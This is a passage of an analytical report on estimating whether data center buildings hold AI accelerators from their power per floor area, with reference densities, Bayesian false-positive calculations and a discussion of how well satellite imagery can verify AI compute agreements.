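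Vehicles are weaker evidence. Epoch AI judged Building 1 at Abilene complete partly because many cars were neatly parked beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. At Fairwater Atlanta, Epoch AI took equipment lying around Building 4 as a sign that commissioning was still under way. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that vehicles at a finished site show only that staff are probably there. Comparing a building with a neighbor known to be running is more useful than counting cars.

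A dated company filing can link a site's chips to its power. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets this as power for the servers alone and adds its usual IT overhead to get 239 MW. It matches the cluster to an October 2025 image in which the turbines looked connected. The September chiller count gives 200 MW, which is 16% below the 239 MW estimate (own arithmetic). The filing, the power supply and the cooling all support the conclusion that the accelerators were running in October 2025.

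## Densities of known cloud and AI buildings

Abilene's 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) is about twice the average for large American data centers, but the average doesn't show how much ordinary buildings vary. A new building at 2.5 kW/m² (232 W/ft²) could be a fairly dense cloud building or a sparse AI building. To judge which is more likely, an analyst needs the range of densities for both kinds.

### The spread among 403 large data centers

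The largest set of reference values comes from Guidi and colleagues, who studied 403 American facilities that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. They had capacity figures for 397 facilities and estimated the capacity of the other six. The median density is 1.56 kW/m² (145 W/ft²), and the middle half of the facilities range from 1.11 to 2.14 kW/m² (103 to 199 W/ft²).

The upper end of this middle range is 1.9 times the lower end, so ordinary variation is almost as large as the 2.1-fold difference between Abilene and the median building. Abilene's density is only 1.5 times the upper quartile (own arithmetic).

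Hot weather might be expected to raise the ratio, since cooling plant adds to facility power but not always to floor area. The sample shows little sign of this:

| Climate | Facilities | Median density | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot all year | 13 | 1.55 kW/m² (144 W/ft²) | 1.19–1.75 kW/m² (111–163 W/ft²) |
| Hot summer | 276 | 1.60 kW/m² (149 W/ft²) | 1.16–2.10 kW/m² (108–195 W/ft²) |
| Cold all year | 98 | 1.54 kW/m² (143 W/ft²) | 1.04–2.56 kW/m² (97–238 W/ft²) |

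The medians for different climates differ by about 4%, far less than buildings within the same climate do. An analyst can therefore compare a building in Texas with one in Iowa without adjusting for the weather. The result for places that are hot all year is less certain because it is based on only 13 facilities.

Guidi and colleagues don't publish densities by state, but their state totals allow a rough estimate. A state's total capacity is its annual electricity use divided by 8,760 hours and by the central load factor of 0.58. Dividing that capacity by total floor area (the number of facilities times their average floor area) gives the average density. Nine of the ten states in their main table fall between 1.3 and 1.9 kW/m² (117 to 173 W/ft²; own arithmetic). Larger buildings aren't consistently denser, though Nebraska's average facility is both larger and denser than Iowa's, at 51,000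 m² and 1.7 kW/m² (157 W/ft²) compared with 42,000 m² and 1.3 kW/m² (117 W/ft²).

Wyoming is the exception, with two facilities that average about 118 MW on 18,000 m² each, or 6.6 kW/m² (609 W/ft²; own arithmetic). They may be unusually dense, or the figure may come from dividing a whole campus's capacity by the floor area of one building. The study doesn't give enough detail to tell. A reference sample can contain the same mismatches between capacity and floor area as an analyst's own measurements, so its extreme values are less reliable than its median and quartiles.

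Guidi and colleagues check their figures against a Goldman Sachs projection that AI would raise average density from 1.74 kW/m² (162 W/ft²) to 1.90 kW/m² (176 W/ft²) by 2027. The starting value is close to theirs. The projected rise is only 9% (own arithmetic), which is plausible for an average over many older buildings but is of little use for estimating the density of a new one.

### Predicting capacity from floor area

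Guidi and colleagues estimated the six missing capacities with a model trained on the facilities with known capacity. The model uses a building's floor area, its climate and its balancing authority, the organization that keeps electricity supply and demand equal in that part of the grid. It is built from gradient-boosted regression trees, a method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

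They tested the model by predicting the capacities of facilities left out of its training. R², the usual score for such a test, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average every time. The last column gives the average error as a density for a building of the sample's median size, 20,400 m² (own arithmetic).

| Facilities hidden during training | R² | Average error | Error in density |
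|---|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 0.81 | 8.1 MW | 0.40 kW/m² (37 W/ft²) |
| A random 15%, repeated many times | 0.49 | 10.4 MW | 0.51 kW/m² (47 W/ft²) |
| Whole grid regions | 0.67 | 12.3 MW | 0.60 kW/m² (56 W/ft²) |
| Whole states | 0.61 | 11.8 MW | 0.58 kW/m² (54 W/ft²) |
| Whole climates | 0.28 | 13.5 MW | 0.66 kW/m² (62 W/ft²) |

The first R², 0.81, overstates the accuracy. A random 15% is only about 60 facilities, so the result depends heavily on which ones are picked, and repeating the test lowers R² to 0.49. Hiding whole grid regions gives a higher R² than the repeated random test, even though the average error is larger. This can happen because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it more than many moderate ones.

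The model explains little of the variation when tested on whole climates hidden from it, which Guidi and colleagues consider the best guide to how well it would work in unfamiliar places. They use the model only to fill gaps, and leaving out the six facilities with estimated values changes total electricity use by about 1%, so the median density hardly depends on the model.

The model's errors are more useful to an analyst than its accurate predictions, because density can indicate what a building contains only where capacity differs from what floor area, climate and region predict. Some of this unexplained variation may come from accelerators, but the rest could come from operators' designs, extra storeys, half-finished buildings or wrong records, and the study cannot separate these causes.

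### Limits of the sample

The most important limitation is that Guidi and colleagues could not tell AI sites from general-purpose ones. They believe specialized AI facilities were still relatively few, so the median probably describes cloud buildings fairly well. But if AI buildings are concentrated in the top quarter, the upper quartile for cloud buildings alone would be lower than 2.14 kW/m² (199 W/ft²), and Abilene would stand out more.

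The capacities come from a commercial database, and the license doesn't allow the researchers to publish data on individual facilities. They have released their code with artificial data in place of the real records. Outsiders can rerun the calculations but can't look up a building, check its floor area or find out whether it holds accelerators.

The license also makes it hard to check whether the capacities in the database are facility power or IT power. Guidi and colleagues treat them all as facility power, but data center companies often advertise IT power, and some of their figures may have entered the database unchanged. If all the capacities were IT power, a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would raise the median density to 1.9 to 2.2 kW/m² (174 to 203 W/ft²), and Abilene would be only 1.5 to 1.7 times as dense as the median building (own arithmetic). This is an extreme case, but even a partial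 mix would overstate the gap between Abilene and the median.

The study's coverage is also incomplete. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* compares the study with utility figures for Virginia, where the 142 facilities sampled use about 15% of the electricity sold. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The percentages cover different territories and periods, but the gap suggests that the sample omits many Virginia data centers, which could be denser or less dense than those included.

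The study also selected facilities with capacities in the tens of megawatts, which leaves out most company server rooms and small rented sites. Its quartiles suit comparisons with a large new building, but they don't describe data centers in general. The average facility in the sample has a capacity of 39.9 MW, roughly a quarter that of one Abilene building.

In Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026), Can Hankendi, a data center researcher at Boston University who did not take part in the study, called the assumptions "reasonable" and the results "ballpark numbers". Guidi told the same outlet that the numbers "are already outdated in a way" because the industry is changing so fast. That matters for density in particular because the sample ends in April 2025, before the first Abilene building opened.

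A journal version appeared in *Nature Sustainability* on November 16, 2026, according to Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*. The facilities' estimated carbon dioxide emissions fell from about 45 million metric tons in the preprint to 25.7 million in the journal version. According to New Atlas' *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*, estimated emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from 545 grams to 314 grams, or from well above the national average to slightly below it.

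The electricity estimate stayed at 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. It is capacity multiplied by hours and a load factor, so the capacity data probably did not change either. The densities given here come from the preprint and most likely still hold, although the researchers could have revised some floor areas without affecting the electricity total.

### Buildings with matching figures

The sample gives a range for mostly ordinary data centers but includes no named AI buildings. For those, we have to combine floor areas and power figures from separate sources. We calculated every density in the table by dividing facility power by gross floor area. Where a source gives IT power, we multiplied it by a peak PUE to estimate facility power, using 1.2 for Microsoft's own building and 1.2 to 1.4 for Building 9.

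| Building | Facility power | Gross floor area | Density | Date | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, main building | 150 MW | 72,900 m² | 2.1 kW/m² (191 W/ft²) | May 2025 | MLGW, Epoch AI |
| Colossus 1, main building | 300 MW | 72,900 m² | 4.1 kW/m² (382 W/ft²) | Planned for December 2025 | MLGW, Epoch AI |
| Stargate Abilene, each of Buildings 1–8 | 147 MW | 45,050 m² | 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
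| Abilene Building 9, for Microsoft | 403–470 MW | 68,600 m² | 5.9–6.9 kW/m² (546–637 W/ft²) | Design, 2026 | Crusoe, Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
| Microsoft standard building | 58 MW | 23,200 m² | 2.5 kW/m² (230 W/ft²) | October 2024 | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Digital Realty SJC37 | 48–67 MW | 39,900 m² | 1.2–1.7 kW/m² (112–156 W/ft²) | Design, no equipment yet | Tom's Hardware |

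The first four rows cover ten AI buildings but provide far less information than ten independent cases would. The eight older buildings at Abilene share one design and one power estimate, so they count as a single observation, yet they would dominate an average of all ten buildings. Colossus 1 appears twice because its grid supply doubled, and the figure for Building 9 is a design figure.

The Abilene row has a later date than the construction table because Epoch AI has updated its estimate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 824 MW of IT power at the campus in November 2026. This is eight times the 103 MW of one building, so the figure appears to include all eight buildings as operational, with an estimated date for the last two.

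Colossus 1 shows how much an AI building's density can change while its floor area stays the same. At 150 MW, its density was slightly below the upper quartile of the 403 facilities. Because xAI took over an existing factory, the building's size was unrelated to the power the company could get, whereas the developer of a purpose-built site chooses both.

The two conventional rows should also be read with caution. Ontiveros and colleagues present the Microsoft building as an example of a modern data center but don't say what it contains. Its 20 generators provide a rough check on the power estimate. At 3 MW each, they could supply 60 MW, or 2.6 kW/m² (240 W/ft²; own arithmetic), which is close to the table's value. The check isn't fully independent, because counting generators is one of the methods Ontiveros and colleagues use for their estimates.

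It is unclear whether the 48 MW planned for SJC37 is IT power or facility power. The lower density assumes facility power, and the higher assumes IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4. Both densities are within the middle half of the 403 facilities or very close to it.

### Sites without a usable floor area

Several of the largest AI sites are missing from the table because their published power figures have no matching floor area. For example, Epoch AI notes that the total area of the main buildings at Hyperion, Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, is not yet known.

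At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the power estimate of 443 MW covers only the first building, while the reported 111,000 m² covers all the buildings on the site. That area may also be the buildings' footprint, which would count only one floor of a two-storey building. Even if the first building occupied the entire area on two floors, its density would be 2.0 kW/m² (185 W/ft²; own arithmetic). If the reported figures are right, its true density must be higher, by an unknown amount.

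For three other sites, the power estimates can at least show what a given roof area would imply about density. The IT power figures are Epoch AI's for November 2026, and the facility power figures use its default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and Microsoft and 1.4 for xAI. The last two columns are our own calculations.

| Site | IT power | Facility power | Floor area at the median of 1.56 kW/m² (145 W/ft²) | Floor area at Abilene's 3.3 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) |
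|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 798,000 m² | 381,000 m² |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 849,000 m² | 406,000 m² |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 763 MW | 489,000 m² | 234,000 m² |

If the operating buildings at New Carlisle had the density of a typical large data center, they would need about as much floor area as 18 Abilene buildings. If their traced roofs cover half that area, their density is similar to Abilene's. This comparison depends on Epoch AI's power estimates, which can be off by a factor of 1.4 or more.

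Adding these sites with guessed floor areas would make the reference table longer but no more reliable. If the guesses came from Abilene's floor area per megawatt, the new rows would repeat Abilene's density.

### Differences between operators' designs

Large cloud companies tend to build the same design many times, so who operates a building can explain much of its density. The clearest comparison is between Google's buildings and Meta's older "H" design. Ontiveros and colleagues use generator counts and building sizes to calculate that Google's buildings are more than three times as dense. An H building has up to 36 generators and a Google building has 34, but the Google building is less than half as large.

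Those numbers alone would give Google's building 1.9 times the power per floor area if all the generators were equally powerful and the building were exactly half the size. Google also uses larger generators, which would have to be about 1.6 times as powerful to bring the factor to three at that building size (own arithmetic).

Two standard designs differ in density by a factor of three, while the lower and upper quartiles of the 403 facilities differ by a factor of 1.9. Differences between operators' designs could therefore produce most of the variation in the sample, even if the buildings all contained the same amount of AI hardware.

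Ontiveros and colleagues don't give the density of either design in the public part of their article, but the ratio limits the possible values. If an H building had 1.11 kW/m² (103 W/ft²), the lower quartile of the sample, a Google building would have more than 3.3 kW/m² (309 W/ft²), as much as Abilene. If the Google building were at the upper quartile of 2.14 kW/m² (199 W/ft²), the H building would have less than 0.7 kW/m² (66 W/ft²; own arithmetic). Either way, a single reference value for "cloud buildings" would be wrong for at least one of the two companies.

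Google's design is also hard to classify as conventional, because the company has long used its own TPUs and Epoch AI lists Google sites among the largest AI data centers. A dense Google building may hold TPUs, ordinary servers or both, and the design was already dense before the current generation of AI racks.

Microsoft's designs vary widely in density. Its standard building has about 2.5 kW/m² (230 W/ft²), which is above the sample's upper quartile. The three buildings it plans in Rome, Georgia, would average 2.7 kW/m² (254 W/ft²) if the 422 MW in the filing is facility power, or 3.3 kW/m² (305 W/ft²) if it is IT power and the peak PUE is 1.2 (own arithmetic). The first value is close to the density of Microsoft's standard building, and the second is close to Abilene's. Building 9, which Crusoe is developing for Microsoft, would have at least twice the density of the standard building,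 partly because some of its cooling and electrical plant is in separate buildings.

Reference densities from Meta's older campuses don't apply to its newer AI halls, and no comparable figures are available for those halls.

The most useful comparison for a new building is therefore a recent building by the same operator. If there is none, the quartiles of the 403 facilities are a fallback. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. At 2.5 kW/m² (232 W/ft²), a new Microsoft building would match the company's standard design. The same value at a Meta site would almost rule out an H building, because Google's standard buildings would then need more than 7.5 kW/m² (697 W/ft²; own arithmetic), which is higher than any AI building in the table.

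## How well the ratio separates AI halls from other data centers

An "AI building" here means a data center that uses most of its power for accelerators. Operators' designs differ so much that no single power density separates AI buildings from cloud buildings. An analyst can still choose a threshold, flag every building above it as a probable AI building, and estimate how often that will be wrong.

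The sensitivity of this test is the share of AI buildings that lie above the threshold. A false positive is a building above the threshold that isn't an AI building, and the false-positive rate is the share of all non-AI buildings that end up there. The base rate is the share of AI buildings among the candidates before anyone has measured them. Together they give the probability that a flagged building is an AI building:

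probability = base rate × sensitivity ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Even when a test has a low false-positive rate, most of the buildings it flags can be false positives if AI buildings are rare among the candidates. Suppose the rate is 5%, the test detects half of the AI buildings, and one candidate in 100 is an AI building. About ten of every eleven flagged buildings would then be false positives (own arithmetic).

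### The nearest published tests

No one appears to have published a test of whether power density can distinguish AI sites from other data centers. The closest work is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The 100% sensitivity above 10 MW doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake, and the paper cautions that the figure comes from a single analysis.

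Their argument about cooling equipment comes closer to using the ratio. A site with 10,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA GPU, needs about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 m², or 5 kW/m² (465 W/ft²; own arithmetic). A site using that much power would probably have cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out.

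Both methods separate data centers from other buildings, but not AI data centers from cloud data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the size of a load doesn't identify a site as AI.

A proper test would need a list of buildings with known contents, including some without accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so an analyst can't assume that a building missing from it is a cloud building. Guidi and colleagues studied 403 facilities whose densities are known but whose contents are not. Nobody has measured the ratio's error rates, and the ones below are an illustration based on that sample and a few AI buildings.

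### How many ordinary buildings exceed Abilene

Stargate Abilene's density of 3.26 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) is a natural first threshold. Guidi and colleagues publish quartiles but not the share of facilities above a given density, so estimating that share requires fitting a curve to the quartiles. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the densities follow a bell curve, is a reasonable choice because densities can't be negative and tend to differ by multiples.

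The quartiles of a bell curve are 1.349 standard deviations apart. The sample's quartiles of 1.11 and 2.14 kW/m² (103 and 199 W/ft²) therefore give the standard deviation of the logarithms:

ln(2.14 ÷ 1.11) ÷ 1.349 = 0.49

Abilene's distance from the median of 1.56 kW/m² (145 W/ft²) is:

ln(3.26 ÷ 1.56) ÷ 0.49 = 1.5 standard deviations

About 6.5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which corresponds to 26 of the 403 facilities. Fitting the curve only to the upper half of the published range gives 5.8%, and only to the lower half gives 7.2% (own arithmetic).

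The main uncertainty is the shape of the curve above the upper quartile, where there are no published values to fit. The curve may include too many very dense buildings, since its mean is 1.76 kW/m² (163 W/ft²) and Guidi and colleagues report an average of about 1.6 kW/m² (149 W/ft²). The two figures may not be comparable, though, because an average weighted by floor area can be lower than a simple average over facilities.

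The share also varies with climate, even though the median densities hardly do. Densities vary more among the 98 facilities in places that are cold all year, and a curve fitted to their quartiles puts 13% of them above Abilene's density, compared with 5% of the 276 facilities in places with hot summers (own arithmetic). The same threshold may therefore produce more than twice the rate of false positives in a cold climate.

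### The probability that a flagged building holds AI

The sensitivity is harder to estimate because few AI buildings have matching figures for power and floor area. If Abilene has the median density for an AI building, half of all AI buildings are denser and the sensitivity at 3.26 kW/m² is 50%. For lower thresholds, the table also assumes that the densities of AI buildings spread around Abilene's as widely as those of the 403 facilities spread around their median. The last two columns give the probability that a building above the threshold is an AI building (own arithmetic).

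| Threshold | AI buildings above it | Other buildings above it | If 1 candidate in 10 is AI | If 1 in 2 is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.26 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) | 50% | 6.5% | 46% | 88% |
| 2.0 kW/m² (186 W/ft²) | 84% | 30% | 23% | 73% |

At a base rate of one in ten, 1,000 candidates include 100 AI buildings and 900 others. The higher threshold flags 50 of the AI buildings and about 59 of the others, so a flagged building is slightly more likely to be a false positive than an AI building. The lower threshold flags 84 of the AI buildings, but also about 274 of the others.

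The lower threshold is still better for choosing which buildings to study further, because it misses only 16 of the 100 AI buildings, while the higher one is better for supporting a claim about a particular building. Neither can rule out AI where AI buildings are common. If half of the buildings are AI buildings, a building below 3.26 kW/m² has a 35% chance of being one, and a building below 2.0 kW/m² has a 19% chance (own arithmetic).

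The 50% sensitivity is based on a handful of designs. With a base rate of one in ten, a sensitivity of 30% would lower the probability at the higher threshold from 46% to 34%, and a sensitivity of 80% would raise it to 58% (own arithmetic).

A threshold also discards information, because a building just above it counts the same as one at twice the density. Comparing the heights of the two curves at the measured density avoids this. At exactly 3.26 kW/m², the curve for AI buildings is about three times as high as the other, so a base rate of one in ten becomes a probability of 26%. The 46% in the table is higher because it averages over all flagged buildings, including much denser ones. At 5.9 kW/m² (546 W/ft²), the lower estimate for Building 9 at Abilene, the probability is 69%. The curves cross at about 2.3 kW/m² (210 W/ft²), and a density below that puts the probability of AI below the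 base rate (own arithmetic).

### Choosing the base rate

The base rate affects the result more than the choice between these two thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity goes to non-AI work. On that evidence, one in ten is a plausible base rate for data centers in general. But the estimate measures electricity, and if AI sites are larger than average, they make up a smaller share of buildings than of power. The estimate is also from 2024, and AI's share has probably grown since.

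The one-in-two figure is an assumption meant for large new buildings, many of which developers have announced as AI sites. An analyst who looks only at these buildings should also compare them with new cloud buildings, because new cloud buildings may be denser than the older ones in the sample.

If the median new cloud building were as dense as Microsoft's standard building, at about 2.5 kW/m² (230 W/ft²), and the spread stayed the same, 29% of new cloud buildings would exceed Abilene's density. The probability that a flagged building is an AI hall would then fall from 88% to 63% (own arithmetic). Raising the base rate for new construction while keeping the old false-positive rate therefore makes the test look better than it is.

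### AI buildings already in the sample

The 6.5% may be too high for a different reason. Some of the estimated 26 facilities above Abilene's density may be AI buildings, which should not count as false positives because the test classifies them correctly.

If 20 of the 403 facilities were AI buildings and half of them exceeded the threshold, ten of the 26 flagged facilities would be correctly identified. The false-positive rate would then fall to about 4.2%, and at a base rate of one in ten, the probability that a flagged building is an AI building would rise from 46% to 57%. If 40 were AI buildings and half of them also exceeded the threshold, the false-positive rate would be 1.7% and the probability 76% (own arithmetic).

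The range from 46% to 76% is due entirely to uncertainty about what a few dozen buildings contain. Identifying the contents of the densest buildings would narrow the range more than any improvement to the curve. Only the researchers or the database's owner could do this, because the facility data is confidential.

Any mismatches between power and floor area in the sample inflate the false-positive rate too, although a careful analyst would make fewer of them.

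### Errors in the power figure

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst knows a candidate's power exactly. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power from cooling equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a building at Abilene's true density, errors within that factor would give readings from 2.3 to 4.6 kW/m² (216 to 424 W/ft²).

Random errors push some cloud buildings over the threshold and some AI buildings under it. A shared error, such as a wrong assumption about peak PUE or the type of cooling unit, shifts every candidate in the same direction. The table uses a threshold of 3.26 kW/m² (own arithmetic).

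| Error in power | AI buildings flagged | Other buildings flagged | If 1 in 10 is AI | If 1 in 2 is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.5% | 46% | 88% |
| Random, 80% within a factor of 1.4 | 50% | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| All estimates 1.4 times too high | 75% | 21% | 29% | 79% |
| All estimates 1.4 times too low | 24% | 1.4% | 66% | 95% |

Random errors increase false positives because far more cloud buildings lie just below the threshold than just above it. The errors move as many AI buildings above the threshold as below it, since the threshold is at the AI buildings' assumed median.

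The last row has the highest probabilities because underestimating power has the same effect as raising the threshold to 4.6 kW/m². This doesn't make the test better overall, since it leaves three quarters of the AI buildings unflagged. An analyst who prefers cautious power estimates will have more reliable flags but a much less complete list.

Shared errors are more serious because averaging over many buildings doesn't remove them. With a base rate of one in ten, they move the probability between 29% and 66%, a wider range than the one from the unknown AI sites in the sample.

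### The dispute over what imagery can distinguish

Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about a data center from the outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because the number, type and power use of the chips are hard to determine from an image. Scher and Thiergart write more specifically that satellite information is "unlikely to differentiate AI vs. non-AI data centers".

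Scher and Thiergart consider a government that secretly breaks an international agreement and has the money to hide it. Instead of using one huge site, it could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers and train a model across all of them, with some loss of efficiency. Each site would have 5,000 GPUs and need about 6 MW, about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes use. Hundreds of existing data centers have enough power for that.

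The ratio would be nearly useless against this strategy. The average facility in Guidi and colleagues' sample has a capacity of 39.9 MW, so a 6 MW cluster would use about 15% of it (own arithmetic). If the operator removed ordinary servers to free up the power, the building's density wouldn't change.

Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could also hide differences in cooling equipment, partly because some H100s are air-cooled. That argument is weaker for the newest racks, which need liquid cooling, but a government could keep using older chips. They also note that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, computing that took 6 MW would take about 1.5 MW three years later (own arithmetic).

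Even large hidden sites would be hard to pick out if they were rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If there were 1,000 and ten of them secretly held AI accelerators, the higher threshold would flag five of the ten and about 64 others, given the error rates above and exact power figures. Only 7% of the flagged buildings would be secret AI sites (own arithmetic). Inspectors would have to visit about 70 buildings instead of 1,000, but they would miss half of the secret sites.

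Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists mostly study sites whose owners aren't hiding them, so the cooling equipment is usually in plain view. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling, such as Amazon's standard building, to become less practical as power densities rise. If that is right, visible equipment will become a better guide to the capacity of large sites.

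Images can answer some narrower questions well, such as whether a site has more gas turbines than its permit covers. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of xAI's Colossus, whose permit covers 15 turbines. An image from October 2025 showed 12, and counting them required no knowledge of what was inside the building.

Neither organization claims to see the chips. The Federation of American Scientists writes that ordinary satellite images can't show GPUs, racks or other indoor equipment, and that finding data centers from scratch may not be feasible because many look too generic. The federation concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch AI chooses which sites to study largely from news reports, company statements and earlier research, and often infers the type of chip from the owner's purchases and the opening date. The visible equipment mainly shows how much power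 the site can use.

Epoch AI puts the current IT power of Google's data center in Omaha at 237 MW, based partly on satellite images and Epoch AI's cooling model. It separately names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative".

Much of the dispute is about two different questions. Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists have good evidence that an outsider can use images to estimate the capacity of a large, openly built site, but Heim, Pilz, Scher and Thiergart doubt, with good reason, that the same images reveal the type of workload. Scher and Thiergart accept that satellites can detect data center construction. They recommend monitoring both buildings and chips, but think that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where deception is less of a concern.

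Sources still disagree about large sites that someone is trying to hide. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one layer of verification for future AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them most useful as a first filter for sites with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, but add that active concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. No public test has settled how often such concealment would succeed.

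Megawatts per floor area uses evidence about capacity to infer workload, so it has the weaknesses of both. Better power measurements would help only a little. With a base rate of one AI hall in ten buildings, using exact figures instead of cooling estimates with random errors would raise the probability that a flagged building is an AI hall from 38% to 46%. Evidence about the owner can help much more. If chip purchases or a company statement raised the base rate to one in two, the same cooling estimates would give a probability of 85%.

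## Buildings that give a false reading

A building usually falls on the wrong side of a threshold for a reason an analyst can look for, although the error rates above treat misclassification as random. The cases below use the same two thresholds: 3.26 kW/m² (303 W/ft²) to support a claim about one building, and 2.0 kW/m² (186 W/ft²) to choose buildings for further study. They exclude missed storeys and unfinished sites, which are measurement errors.

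### Amazon's buildings without visible cooling

Amazon cools its standard building with outside air and puts no large fans around it. Seven such buildings at a campus in Indiana hold nearly 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips and have 398 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. That works out to about 71,000 chips and 57 MW per building.

However, the power density of these buildings isn't low. Cleanview's *AWS New Carlisle* lists one of them at 69 MW and 230,000 ft² (about 21,400 m²), which gives 3.2 kW/m² (300 W/ft²; own arithmetic). That is about 1% below Abilene, a difference much smaller than the error in most power estimates. Multiplying Epoch AI's IT power figure by its default peak PUE of 1.2 gives 68 MW per building, which agrees with Cleanview's figure, although both sources may rely on the same permit.

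The false reading comes from the power estimate, because an analyst who counts fans finds almost none and may take the building for a warehouse or a small data center. The analyst can instead look for rows of backup generators and chimneys on the roof, both of which Epoch AI uses to follow construction at the site, and then estimate power from the generators' air permit rather than from the cooling equipment. But if Amazon uses the same design for ordinary cloud servers, those buildings would also have about 3.2 kW/m², so recognizing the design isn't enough to identify the chips.

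The lack of visible cooling units also makes it harder to tell when a building starts running. Epoch AI counted Buildings 8 to 16 as operational by March 2026, based on the age of their roofs and the state of their generators. These appear to be the nine buildings on the south campus. According to Baxtel's *Amazon*, Amazon said in November that eight of the nine would go live within weeks and the last in early 2027. Baxtel reports that Amazon confirmed only the seven buildings on the north campus as operational. If only those seven are running, Epoch AI's total of 1,037 MW would be 2.6 times the IT power in service (own arithmetic), and an analyst should use only those seven for a comparison.

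### Air-cooled and converted halls

Accelerators that need liquid cooling can run in a hall without water pipes if extra equipment passes their heat to the room's air. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes how Meta does this with NVIDIA's GB200. Two racks together hold 72 GPUs and draw about 140 kW, and four racks beside them contain only cooling equipment. The six racks average about 23 kW each (own arithmetic), just above the usual range for conventional racks.

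This spacing has a much smaller effect on the density of the whole building. The group takes up five more rack positions than a single NVL72 rack, or about 15 m² more at 3 m² per position. An Abilene building already has about 64 m² of gross floor area per accelerator rack. Another 15 m² per rack would lower the building's density by 19%, to 2.6 kW/m² (245 W/ft²; own arithmetic). If the racks fitted into spare hall space, the density wouldn't change.

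A low reading is more likely to come from an old building's limited power supply. Meta built a cluster of 129,000 H100s in late 2023 by emptying five data center buildings. At the estimated 10 to 12 MW per 10,000 H100s cited earlier, the cluster would need about 129 to 155 MW. If the five buildings were as large as Meta's traditional ones in New Albany, Ohio, which average 500,000 ft² (about 46,500 m²), the cluster would draw only 0.56 to 0.67 kW/m² (52 to 62 W/ft²; own arithmetic). Unless the buildings had a lot of unused power capacity, they would fall below both thresholds, and probably below the lower quartile of large American data centers, even though they were full of GPUs.

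Such a conversion may leave few traces outside, because the building already has its generators and cooling plant. Electricity use is a better sign, since a full conversion to AI training could raise consumption by 7% to 56% without any new electrical supply (own arithmetic, using the load factors given earlier). Meta publishes annual electricity use for New Albany. A sudden rise in such figures is a good reason to look for permits for interior work, though it doesn't prove a conversion.

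A partial conversion is harder to detect. Suppose an operator fills a quarter of a 40,000 m² cloud building with accelerators at Abilene's density and leaves the rest at the median of 1.56 kW/m² (145 W/ft²). The building would have about 79 MW and a density of 1.98 kW/m² (184 W/ft²), just under the lower threshold, and could hold about 11,000 GPUs (own arithmetic). Accelerators would use only 41% of its power, so it wouldn't count as an AI building under the definition used here. The classification would be correct, but the GPUs would go undetected. New cooling units along only one part of the building might reveal them.

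### What Ajman's 100,000 m² covers

Khazna's planned data center in Ajman seems to be the clearest case of an AI building with low power density. The company announced an AI-optimized facility of 100 MW and 100,000 m², which is 1.0 kW/m² (93 W/ft²; own arithmetic). That is below the lower quartile for large American data centers.

Neither number fits the definition of building power density. Barakat (2025) and Khazna confirm that the 100 MW is IT power, so facility power would be about 140 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4.

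The area is less certain. Khazna's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024) calls the site a "100k SQM facility", which could mean the building or the land. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* reports that the project will cover 100,000 m². Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* lists the same figure as the site area.

AUH6, another Khazna building, in Abu Dhabi, helps to decide between these readings. According to Barakat, it has 31.8 MW of IT power in a 20,000 m² building on a 50,000 m² plot. The table applies the same ratio of building to land to Ajman (own arithmetic).

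| Meaning of 100,000 m² | Gross floor area | Density at 140 MW |
|---|---|---|
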